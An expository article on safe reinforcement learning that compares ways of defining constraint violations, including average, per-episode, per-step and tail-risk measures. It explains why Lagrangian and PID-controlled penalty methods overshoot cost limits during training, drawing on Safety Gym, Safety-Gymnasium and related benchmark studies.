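# Constraint Satisfaction and Tail Risk During Training in Safe Reinforcement Learning

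## What counts as a constraint violation during training

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to do a task well while keeping some undesirable behaviour, such as collisions or excess speed, within a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error, receiving a number (the reward) after each action and gradually favouring the actions that bring more reward. This procedure does not stop the agent from trying harmful actions while it learns. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product, where some of the movements it tries could damage the arm or the plant, or hurt people working nearby.

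Researchers therefore give the agent a constraint as well as a goal, and they judge a training method partly by how often the agent violates the constraint. But they define "violation" in several ways, and the same hundred runs of a robot could contain no violations under one definition and a thousand under another. Whether a method should act before a violation or correct itself afterwards also depends on the definition, so the definitions come first.

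### The constrained Markov decision process

For example, a small wheeled robot might move around a floor with goals and hazard zones. At every step it reads its sensors, picks an action, such as a push forward or a turn, and receives a reward and a cost. The reward is positive when the robot gets closer to its goal. The cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, and training changes that rule. An *episode* is one run from a fresh starting position until the task ends or time runs out.

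Adding up the costs $c_t$ of all the steps in an episode gives its total cost $C$, and adding up the rewards gives its total reward. Both totals vary from one episode to the next, because the layout of the floor, the starting position and the robot's own random choices vary. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average total reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ for its average total cost. The standard formulation of the problem, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), is then

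$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit, which some papers call the budget. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show the difficulties.

The limit is usually well above zero. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, set $d = 25$ for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. For the robot, that allows an average of 25 steps per episode inside a hazard, or 2.5 percent of a full-length episode. A policy can enter a hazard in every episode and still satisfy this constraint.

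Many papers also discount the sums, multiplying a cost $t$ steps into the future by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that distant costs count for less. Tetteh and Fleming train their agents on discounted quantities but evaluate them on undiscounted totals. The quantity an algorithm constrains is therefore not always the one reported in the results.

If the designer subtracts the cost from the reward, say half a point for each step in a hazard, nobody knows beforehand how many hazard steps the agent will take. That depends on how much reward the shortcuts through the hazards bring. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a weighted sum needs tuning and does not guarantee that the agent meets the constraint. With a CMDP, the designer states the acceptable amount of cost and leaves the algorithm to find the right penalty.

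### Averages, episodes and steps

The CMDP constrains an average. Stricter versions of the problem constrain every episode, or every step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations in common use, and the main differences show up in three of them:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d, \qquad \Pr[C \le d] = 1, \qquad \Pr[c_t \le \xi] = 1 \ \text{ for every step } t.$$

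The left-hand condition is the CMDP constraint again. The middle one requires that practically no episode has a total cost above $d$. The right-hand one caps the cost of each step at $\xi$. For a robot whose cost is either 0 or 1, any cap below 1 means it must never touch a hazard.

Whether to limit the episode total or each step depends on the harm. A limit on the total makes sense where harm accumulates. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) gives energy consumption and the overuse of resources as examples, but treats per-step limits as indispensable for avoiding accidents. Kushwaha and colleagues cite the torque limits of robot joints, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware, so keeping the average low is not enough. However, Wachi and colleagues note that policies which must be safe with certainty usually earn less reward.

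A policy that keeps the cost of every episode within $d$ also keeps the average within $d$, but some episodes can exceed $d$ even when the average does not. Wachi and colleagues show that one can rewrite a limit on the episode total as a limit on each step, which changes during the episode according to how much of the allowance is left. If the robot has already collected a cost of 20 out of 25, the remaining steps may add at most 5 in total, and no single step may add more than what is left at that point.

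Some designers want to limit the probability that anything goes wrong instead. An average-cost constraint can do this if the limit is tight enough. The probability that the robot enters a hazard at least once in an episode can't exceed the average number of steps it spends in hazards per episode, so keeping that average below 0.01 keeps the probability below 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its cost function on this relation but stresses that the two constraints are not equivalent. A robot that gets stuck in a hazard for 100 steps in one episode out of 200 has a failure probability of only 0.5%, but its average cost is 0.5, far above the 0.01 limit. At the usual limit of 25, the relation tells us nothing about the probability of failure, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

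### The expensive episodes

Measures based only on the high-cost end of the distribution fall between a limit on the average and a limit on every episode. Tetteh and Fleming illustrate their use with a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten incurs four times that limit.

*Value at Risk* (VaR) is the cost that only a chosen fraction of episodes exceeds. *Conditional Value at Risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst chosen fraction. If $F_C^{-1}(u)$ denotes the cost below which a share $u$ of episodes falls, then for the worst fraction $\alpha$

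$$\mathrm{VaR} = F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

To estimate the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, one can run 100 episodes and average the ten highest costs. The fraction is best stated in words, because some papers label it 0.1 and others 0.9.

The example also shows how far VaR and CVaR can disagree. Exactly one episode in ten costs more than 0, so the VaR for the worst tenth is 0. It would still be 0 if the ten bad episodes cost 200 each, because VaR marks only where the tail begins. The CVaR is 100, and it would double along with the bad episodes. If each unit of cost stands for one step in a hazard, the same hundred episodes yield these verdicts:

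| Requirement | What the hundred episodes show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | Average of 10 | Met |
| VaR for the worst tenth at most 25 | 0 | Met |
| CVaR for the worst tenth at most 25 | 100 | Broken |
| Every episode at most 25 | Ten episodes above 25 | Broken 10 times |
| No step inside a hazard | 1,000 steps inside hazards | Broken 1,000 times |

A limit on the mean restrains the tail a little. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most ten times the mean, or 250 when the mean is 25. A limit on CVaR can still allow individual episodes to exceed that limit. For example, if the worst tenth consists of nine episodes with a cost of 20 and one with a cost of 70, it averages 25 and meets a CVaR limit of 25.

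### Safe at the end or safe throughout

All of these definitions apply to a given policy. Training produces many policies in succession, and most evaluations report only on the last one. A *training-time violation* is a breach of a constraint by any policy that collects data during training. A method can have many such violations and still produce a final policy that satisfies every constraint.

Constraint violations during training may not matter for an agent in a simulator. A simulated robot that drives into a simulated wall only wastes some computing time. Ray, Achiam and Amodei note in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers train most agents in simulation for this reason, but they expect a shift towards training in the real world because some things, such as how people behave around a machine, are hard to simulate. On a physical machine, early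 policies do real damage. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for this problem, describes the goal using the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. An agent can also learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It then takes no actions during training and can do no harm, but the finished policy still has to work safely when it is deployed.

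The gap between final and training-time safety shows up clearly in experiments. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots with a cost limit of 25, measured how far each method overshot the limit over the course of training:

$$\mathrm{CumViol}(\pi) = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}^{\pi}(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt.$$

Here $\hat{C}^{\pi}(t)$ is the average episode cost of the policy after $t$ steps of training, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ mark the start and end of the run. A result of 0.5 means that the excess, averaged over the run, was half the limit. On a task in which a humanoid robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit, all four methods in the comparison ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training, which a table of final results would not show. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within the limit but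 barely learned the task. P3O, which learned fastest on average across the eight tasks, had the largest violation here, with an average excess greater than the limit. These results come from simulations and matter mainly as a forecast of what the same methods might do on hardware.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows a similar pattern. Its method, which plans with a learned model of the environment, broke the speed limit of a simulated running robot in fewer than two of 100 training episodes. The competing methods, which used no model, broke it far more often, whether or not their final policies were safe. In a car-racing task with a cost limit of zero, even the model-based method could not avoid violations, because an untrained agent will eventually leave the track. Tomilin and colleagues similarly observe that every method noticeably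 exceeded the limit in two of their navigation tasks, because the agent had to find out which behaviours were unsafe before it could avoid them.

Even a count of unsafe steps over all of training doesn't show how long each violation lasted. A robot that enters a hazard fifty times for one step each has the same total as one that stays inside it for fifty steps in a row. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore proposes also recording the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

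Whether an algorithm guarantees safety during training is closely tied to the type of constraint it uses. Wachi and colleagues recorded whether each algorithm in their survey has a safety guarantee during training, after convergence, or both. Only one of the algorithms that learn by interaction under an average-cost limit, DOPE, has a guarantee that covers training, compared with seven of the eight algorithms for a fixed per-step limit. Researchers who chose the stricter per-step limit mostly had in mind applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment, where even one mistake during learning is unacceptable.

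### Where a method can step in

An algorithm can act to limit cost at three points. Before an action, it can check what the policy proposes and replace it if it looks dangerous. Shields do this by using a model of the environment to remove unsafe actions, and Kushwaha and colleagues sketch a driving system in which a filter lets steering and acceleration commands through only if the car keeps a minimum distance. Before a policy update, the algorithm can estimate the changed policy's average cost and hold back a change that would exceed the limit. Or it can make corrections after the costs have been measured. Lagrangian methods do this by raising the weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, when the measured average is above $d$ and lowering it when the average is below.

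An algorithm that intervenes earlier needs more information. If it waits for measured costs, it needs only the measurements. To check an update before applying it, the algorithm must estimate the cost of a policy that has never run. Achiam and colleagues describe this as a known difficulty, and their method approximates the cost from data that the current policy collected. To check an action before taking it, the algorithm must predict where the action leads, using a model or a learned estimate of danger, and the accuracy of that prediction limits the protection.

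A *reactive* method strengthens its correction only after measured cost has exceeded the limit. An *anticipatory* method changes an action or an update because it predicts a breach or because cost is nearing the limit. These labels depend on the time scale. A method that checks each update anticipates the average cost of the next policy, but it does not stop a robot that is rolling towards a hazard halfway through an episode. An agent that slows down after using 20 of its 25 units of cost is reacting to earlier steps and anticipating the episode total. Even a multiplier looks preventive over a long enough period of training, because the penalty that built up after early breaches restrains later policies.

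The type of constraint determines which of these time scales is fast enough. A single entry into a hazard violates a per-step limit, and no later adjustment can undo it, so the protection has to work before the agent acts. One high-cost episode does not by itself violate an average-cost limit, but violations of this kind are harder to observe because the algorithm has to estimate $J_C(\pi)$ from a batch of episodes. By the time the estimate shows a violation, the policy has already been violating the limit for the length of that batch.

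### Why good policies end up near the limit

The CMDP objective pushes training towards policies at the cost limit, where an estimation error can cause a violation. Suppose a careful policy gets a reward of 10 at an average cost of 5, and a hasty one, which cuts through the hazards, gets 26 at a cost of 85. If the limit is 25, the hasty policy is forbidden. But the robot can choose between the two at random at the start of each episode, using the hasty policy a quarter of the time. Its average cost is then exactly 25 and its average reward is 14, so the mixture is allowed and beats the careful policy. Mixing can improve any policy whose average cost is below the limit, as long as some other policy gets more reward. So where a higher cost allows a higher reward, the best permitted policy has an average cost equal to the limit. The optimal policy of a CMDP may therefore have to be random because,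 as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, a mixture of behaviours can meet a limit exactly even if no single fixed choice does.

If each of the two policies has about the same cost in every episode, three in four of the mixture's episodes have a cost of about 5 and the rest have a cost of about 85, more than three times the limit. A limit on average cost permits this, but a limit on every episode would rule it out. So even successful training on the average-cost objective can produce a policy that is unsafe in its worst episodes.

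Mixing also implies that each additional unit of allowance adds at most as much reward as the one before it, and some experimental evidence supports this. When Tomilin and colleagues trained one Lagrangian method under limits of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 lost considerably more reward than raising it from 25 to 35 gained.

Two of the eight CRAX tasks are exceptions at the easiest level, where an agent that ignored cost altogether stayed within the limit, so the constraint had no effect. The argument also concerns the best policy, which an algorithm may well not find. SAC-Lagrangian, tested in the same benchmark, settled at average costs of 5.4 and 0.4 on two tasks. A related method that used most of the allowed cost earned more reward on both, though the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

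Still, a learner that works well will spend much of its time near the cost limit. If the limit is 25 and a policy's true average cost is exactly 25, roughly half of all measurements will exceed 25 by chance, and even a small error in predicting an update's effect can put the next policy over the limit.

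## Lagrangian training in Safety Gym, where the penalty follows the cost

A Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty on cost after each measurement of the policy's average cost. OpenAI compares this to fining a self-driving car for each collision and raising the fine until reckless driving is no longer worthwhile. The method is popular because it is simple and works with almost any learning algorithm. But the penalty starts to grow only after the agent exceeds the limit, and an agent that settles near the limit will exceed it often. Much of the evidence on how much this delay matters comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium.

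### Robots, hazards and a limit of 25

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues built on the physics simulator MuJoCo, has three robots. Point moves on a flat floor, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can attempt three tasks: moving to a series of goal positions (Goal), pressing whichever button is lit (Button), or pushing a box into a target area (Push). The agent gets a small reward for getting closer to the target and a large one for reaching it.

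The floor also contains things to avoid. Hazards are circles that the robot can drive through without resistance, vases are fragile and movable, pillars are rigid, and gremlins are moving objects. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. The cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe contact and 0 at any other step, so nudging a vase counts as much as running into a gremlin. The easier version of Goal has one vase and the easier version of Push has a pillar, but hitting either adds no cost. A total cost of zero in these tasks therefore does not rule out collisions.

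Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels, with no unsafe elements, some, or many. The two levels with unsafe elements give 18 environments with constraints, such as PointGoal1 and DoggoButton2. The layout changes at random with every episode, so an agent cannot memorize a safe route. Safety Gym sets no cost limit. Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their experiments, with episodes of 1,000 steps, and many later studies have kept that limit.

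*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) replaced the underlying software, part of which had been unsupported since 2021, and added new robots and tasks. In its velocity tasks, a simulated walking or hopping robot earns more reward the faster it moves but must stay within a speed limit. In Circle, the robot earns reward by following a circular path, part of which lies beyond a boundary it must not cross. Other additions use camera images, several agents, or a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball while keeping certain finger joints within a narrow range. The companion library SafePO supplies 16 algorithms, which the project compared on 54 environments.

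### What the cost rate counts

To judge safety during training, Ray and colleagues proposed the *cost rate*, the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps the agent has taken since training began:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost over training}}{\text{total steps over training}}.$$

A cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate to a sum of violations because it reflects all unsafe events, including those the limit allows. It also lets researchers compare training runs of different lengths.

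However, the cost rate can hide violations. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. A run that averages a cost of 0 per episode for half of training and 50 for the other half has a cost rate of 0.025, the same as a run that stays at 25 throughout. The measure of excess that Tomilin and colleagues used in CRAX gives the steady run 0 and the swinging run 0.5. The cost rate can also hide a dangerous start if the run is long. An agent that averages 100 per episode for the first million steps still reaches 0.025 after ten million if it averages about 17 for the rest. This matters especially for Lagrangian methods, whose typical fault is swings in cost.

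Ray and colleagues combined the Lagrangian approach with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that keeps each policy change small. They compared this combination, PPO-Lagrangian, with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. Across the 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian's final excess over the limit averaged 2.6 percent of PPO's, and its cost rate was about a quarter of PPO's. In the same experiments, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which estimates the cost of each new policy in advance, failed to meet the limit in almost every environment.

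Along with the cost, PPO-Lagrangian lowered the return (total reward per episode), to only 24 percent of PPO's. On the Doggo environments, its return rounded to zero, although ordinary PPO learned to walk and do the tasks. The cost there was low partly because the agent barely did anything. On the Point environments, where moving is easy, PPO-Lagrangian kept 35 percent of PPO's return. Ray and colleagues also point out that all methods that learn without a model of the environment or a store of past experience have to keep having unsafe experiences in order to learn from them.

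### From a limit to a penalty

The Lagrangian objective combines the average reward and the average cost of a policy $\pi$ into one number:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

This helps because the constrained problem is equivalent to a game against an opponent who looks at each policy and picks the nonnegative $\lambda$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If a policy's cost exceeds $d$, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower $L$ without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the cost is below $d$, any positive $\lambda$ would increase $L$, so the opponent picks zero and $L$ equals the reward. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within the limit.

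Algorithms work on the problem in the opposite order, looking for the multiplier that makes the best achievable $L$ smallest:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ L(\pi, \lambda).$$

Changing the order can alter the answer in general, but not for constrained reinforcement learning, according to a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite. The algorithm then alternates between two kinds of small step. It changes the policy in the direction that increases $J_R - \lambda J_C$, and it changes $\lambda$ in the direction that decreases $L$. Since $L$ changes with $\lambda$ at the rate $-(J_C - d)$, a step of size $\eta$ gives

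$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

In the previous section's mixing example, the careful policy earned 10 at a cost of 5, and the hasty one earned 26 at a cost of 85. Leaving out the constant $\lambda d$, they score $10 - 5\lambda$ and $26 - 85\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda = 0.2$. The hasty policy scores higher below 0.2, and the careful one scores higher above it. At exactly 0.2, both policies and every mixture of them score the same, including the mixture that costs exactly 25. So even the correct multiplier of 0.2 doesn't move the learner towards the limit here, and a small error in the multiplier sends the policy towards a cost of 5 or 85.

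### How late the correction comes

Suppose the average cost is 45, the limit is 25 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. With $\eta = 0.035$, an excess of 20 adds 0.7 to the multiplier at each update. If the multiplier must reach 2.1 to bring the agent back to the limit, that takes three updates. The example in *Lagrangian Methods*, a tutorial for the OmniSafe library of safe learning algorithms, collects 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes, for each update. Three updates therefore take 60 episodes, in which the robot spends 2,700 steps in hazards, 1,200 more than the limit allows. In practice the cost would start to fall after the first update, but the multiplier would then grow more slowly.

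The multiplier is also slow to fall. If the cost then drops to 15, the multiplier decreases by only 0.35 per update and takes six updates, or 120 episodes, to return to zero. For much of that time the agent is more cautious than it needs to be. Once the penalty is gone, the agent pursues reward in ways that raise the cost again.

In common software, the multiplier can rise much more slowly than this formula suggests. SafePO's documentation, *Lagrangian Methods*, also gives a learning rate of 0.035, but the library's code passes the update to Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Under a constant excess, Adam moves the multiplier by about 0.035 per update, whether the excess is 20 or 200. Reaching 2.1 would then take about 60 updates, or 1,200 episodes, which is 12 percent of a ten-million-step training run. Adam also averages recent gradients, so with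 its usual averaging constant of 0.9, the multiplier would keep rising for about ten more updates after a long-standing cost of 45 dropped to 15. The source code of OmniSafe (2023) likewise gives the plain formula in its description but applies the update with whichever optimizer the user selects.

A larger learning rate for the multiplier $\lambda$ would shorten the delay, but OmniSafe's tutorial warns that a large rate or starting value can leave the agent with little reward, while small values can let it violate the constraint. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that proofs of Lagrangian training reaching the best safe policy rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. Many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. The proofs cover only the end of training,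 but Stooke and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay within the limit.

### Why the cost swings up and down

Stooke and colleagues borrowed their solution from control theory, the branch of engineering that designs rules for holding a measured quantity, such as the temperature of a furnace, at a chosen value. As long as $\lambda$ stays above zero, the ordinary update adds up all past excesses:

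$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{i<k} \big(J_C(\pi_i) - d\big).$$

Engineers call this *integral control*. It tends to overshoot because the correction depends on accumulated error instead of the present error.

To analyse the swings, Stooke and colleagues built on a 1988 result by Platt and Barr about a general problem: minimize $f(x)$ while keeping $g(x) = 0$. If $x$ and $\lambda$ change continuously, with $\alpha$ as the learning rate of the multiplier, then

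$$\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha\, g(x).$$

The dots denote rates of change over training, and $\nabla$ denotes a slope. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This has the form of the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls $x$ back towards the constraint, and $A\dot{x}$ acts as friction, which comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. Platt and Barr showed that if $A$ is positive definite, meaning that the friction resists motion in every direction, the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint, but it may swing back and forth on the way.

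The simplest case shows what happens when the friction is missing. Let $x$ be the average cost itself, so that $g(x) = x - d$, and let the reward rise with cost at a constant rate $r$, so that $f(x) = -rx$. The mixtures of the careful and the hasty policy behave like this, with $r = 0.2$. Neither function is curved, so $A$ is zero and

$$\ddot{x} + \alpha\,(x - d) = 0.$$

The cost then oscillates around the limit $d$ forever. The multiplier grows while the cost is above $d$, so it peaks when the cost falls back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. The penalty is therefore largest just as the violation ends, and it pushes the cost far below the limit. Stooke and colleagues saw this quarter-cycle lag when they trained Doggo on the Button task with an ordinary Lagrangian method.

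Real training adds noise, separate updates and a lower bound on $\lambda$, so the equation describes a tendency and can't predict a particular run. Still, it explains why tuning $\eta$ alone is a poor remedy. In the model, a faster multiplier makes the swings shorter and smaller but doesn't make them die out.

### Adding the present and the trend

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the multiplier, which turned it into a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, one of the most widely used tools in engineering:

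$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \partial_k\big).$$

Here $\Delta_k = J_C - d$ is the current excess, which is negative when the cost is below the limit. $I_k$ is the running sum of excesses, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. $\partial_k$ is the increase in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the ordinary method.

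The proportional term supplies the missing friction. In the general equation it changes $A$ to $A + \beta \nabla g \nabla^{\top} g$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the term, and this addition can only increase the damping. In the simple case above, the equation becomes

$$\ddot{x} + \beta\dot{x} + \alpha\,(x - d) = 0,$$

and if $\beta^2 \ge 4\alpha$, a cost that has risen above the limit returns to it without swinging past. The penalty now rises with the cost and starts to ease off as soon as the cost falls, before the violation is over.

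The derivative term can act before any violation happens, because a rising cost makes it positive. The other two terms can't produce a penalty below the limit, since the running sum stays at zero and the present excess is negative. In the simple case, without a proportional term, a derivative term of strength $\gamma$ divides the speed of the cost's first approach to the limit by $1 + \gamma$ and the first overshoot by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 3$, the cost approaches at a quarter of the speed and overshoots half as far. The derivative term does not make later swings die out, but the proportional term does. For the general equation, Stooke and colleagues found that the derivative term weakens both the friction and the pull towards the constraint, and they warn that it may cause instability.

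A short series of measurements shows how the two kinds of multiplier differ. The limit is 25, the ordinary multiplier starts at 0 with $\eta = 0.035$, and the measurement before the series was 10. The proportional, integral and derivative (PID) gains are 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1, the defaults in FSRL, another software library.

| Average cost measured | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|
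| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 22 | 0.25 | 0 |

The PID multiplier starts penalizing the agent when the cost is 20, which is still within the limit, and drops to zero once the cost has fallen back to 22. The ordinary multiplier does nothing until the cost reaches 30 and is still penalizing the agent at 22. The fifth row shows a weakness of the derivative term. When the cost stays at 30, it is no longer rising, so the PID multiplier falls even though the violation continues. Only the small integral term keeps growing. It is also the only term that can hold the cost at the limit in the long run, because the other two terms are zero there and the agent still needs a penalty (0.2 in the example of the two policies) to keep it from drifting towards more reward.

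The prediction is also crude. The derivative term assumes that a rising cost will keep rising, but two measurements of the same policy can differ by several points by chance. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the measurements and compared each with one from 15 updates earlier. At 13,312 steps per update, that comparison spans about 200 episodes, so the controller can predict only a drift in the average cost of successive policies.

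### What the controller achieved

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller with PPO on four Safety Gym environments: PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoGoal2 and DoggoButton1. To compare runs, they added up the excess over the limit across all updates and ignored any shortfall:

$$C_{\mathrm{FOM}} = \sum_k \max\big(\bar{C}_k - d,\ 0\big),$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is the average undiscounted episode cost at update $k$. Unlike the cost rate, this figure of merit does not let safe periods make up for violations. A cost that alternates between 0 and 50 scores 25 on every second update, while a steady 25 scores nothing. The distinction between totals that allow such cancellation and totals that don't also matters for mathematical guarantees. However, $\bar{C}_k$ is still an average, so it can hide a few very costly episodes.

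On DoggoButton1, the ordinary method's cost oscillated at all four limits that Stooke and colleagues tried, from 50 to 200. Adding a proportional term with a gain of 1 damped the swings and preserved good returns. On DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, they varied the integral gain over several orders of magnitude. Raising it made the ordinary method's swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared, as the spring model suggests. But the return dropped because a fast multiplier followed the noise in the cost measurements and jumped between its extremes, so the agent learned almost nothing about reward in some updates. With a proportional term, a moderate integral gain was enough and the penalty stayed fairly steady.

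In all four environments, the proportional term reduced the figure of merit for every integral gain below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the two methods behaved alike. Each result is an average of four runs. In practice, the proportional term helps with tuning as much as it improves the best achievable result, because a designer can choose the integral gain less carefully and still avoid large violations.

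There is less evidence for the derivative term. On DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200, it removed the overshoot from both the ordinary and the proportional-integral versions, and it slowed the rise in cost while the agent was still within the limit. Stooke and colleagues also raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The derivative term made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit and overshoot it less. These results are learning curves. The figure-of-merit comparisons cover only the integral and proportional terms, so they don't measure how much total violation the derivative term prevents or how sensitive it is to its gain.

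The right multiplier also depends on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the best policy stays the same, but $\lambda$ has to be ten times larger and the controller takes correspondingly longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost part of the policy update to the same size as the reward part. On PointGoal1, training then followed almost the same course when they multiplied or divided the rewards by ten.

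OmniSafe's *Case Study* reports a similar advantage for PID control. It compares the episode costs of several algorithms over ten million steps of training on four tasks, with five runs each. PPO-Lagrangian had large swings and high extremes, which OmniSafe attributes to the difficulty of choosing the starting value and learning rate. The PID version reduced the extremes markedly. OmniSafe removed all data points more than three standard deviations from the mean before drawing its plots, so the comparison describes most episodes but may leave out the very worst. However, experiments with Sauté RL, a method that tracks the remaining cost allowance during an episode, found little difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training.

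### Fixed, gradient and PID multipliers compared

Spoor and colleagues made a much larger comparison in a study first released in October 2025 and revised in March 2026. They trained PPO for 35 million steps per run on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with the Point robot and four velocity tasks. In 2,000 of their 2,480 runs, they kept the multiplier fixed at one of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs for each value on each task. They plotted the final returns against the final costs to get a frontier for each task, an estimate of the most reward the agent can earn at each level of cost.

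The slope of this frontier shows how much reward is lost as the cost limit is tightened. For PointButton1 the slope was roughly constant. For PointCircle1 it was steep below a cost of about 20 and flat above. The hopping robot's frontier was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A result at the usual limit of 25 therefore means something different on each task, and Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every algorithm at several limits chosen from the frontier, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1.

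In the remaining 480 runs, they compared three ways of setting the multiplier: the best fixed value according to the frontier, the ordinary gradient update, and a PID update. They tested each method at two limits per task, 10 and 25 for the Point tasks and 25 and 400 for the velocity tasks. Each method had 16 settings, with ten runs per setting.

| Multiplier | Settings with mean final cost above the limit | Settings with the best return within the limit |
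|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Gradient update | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| PID update | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

No method was consistently best, and on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three ended with mean costs above the limit. The mean cost exceeded the limit in 18 of the 48 combinations, by widely varying amounts. The gradient update never exceeded the limit by more than about 11 percent, and its mean cost on PointGoal1 was 25.5 when the limit was 25. The PID update averaged 27.5 on the same task when the limit was 10.

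The fixed multiplier did badly even though it was chosen through an extensive search. With a cost limit of 400, its final costs varied more from run to run than those of either adaptive method on all four velocity tasks. For the two-legged Walker2d robot, its mean cost was 410 with a standard deviation of 319. A fixed penalty contains no information about the limit, so it does not correct a run whose cost drifts away from the limit.

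Spoor and colleagues set the derivative gain of the PID update to zero, so its poor results are not evidence against prediction. They acknowledge that this makes it a proportional-integral controller and that they tested only one set of gains, which they describe as the most common choice in practice. FSRL's default derivative gain is 0.1.

The other two gains were also very small, at 0.0001 each. With a cost of 45 and a limit of 25, the integral term adds 0.002 to the multiplier per update. The plain gradient formula with Spoor and colleagues' rate of 0.035 adds 0.7, so the PID version would need about 350 updates, or seven million of the 35 million training steps, to match one gradient update. Even if an optimizer limits the gradient update to about 0.035, the PID version is still more than ten times slower. Stooke and colleagues had damped their oscillations with proportional gains of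 0.25 and 1, which are hundreds of times larger even after adjusting for their dividing costs by ten. The comparison is therefore better evidence about a slow controller than about a well-tuned one.

Spoor and colleagues calculated these costs over the last 5 percent of training, so they exclude any earlier overshoot. The averages also hide differences between runs. On PointButton1 with a limit of 25, the PID update's mean cost was 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.4, so some of the ten runs must have ended above the limit even though the setting counts as safe. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. How much this would reduce the return depends on the task. With the gradient update, the hopping robot earned a return of about 1,683 under limits of both 25 and 400, so training with a limit far below 400 would not have reduced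 its return. On PointGoal1, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the return from 22.8 to 6.6.

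## Guarantees that count every violation

Experiments like these measure violations on particular tasks and settings. Theorists instead prove upper bounds on the total violation over a training run, which hold for every CMDP of a given size. Most proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions, and many of the early ones let safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

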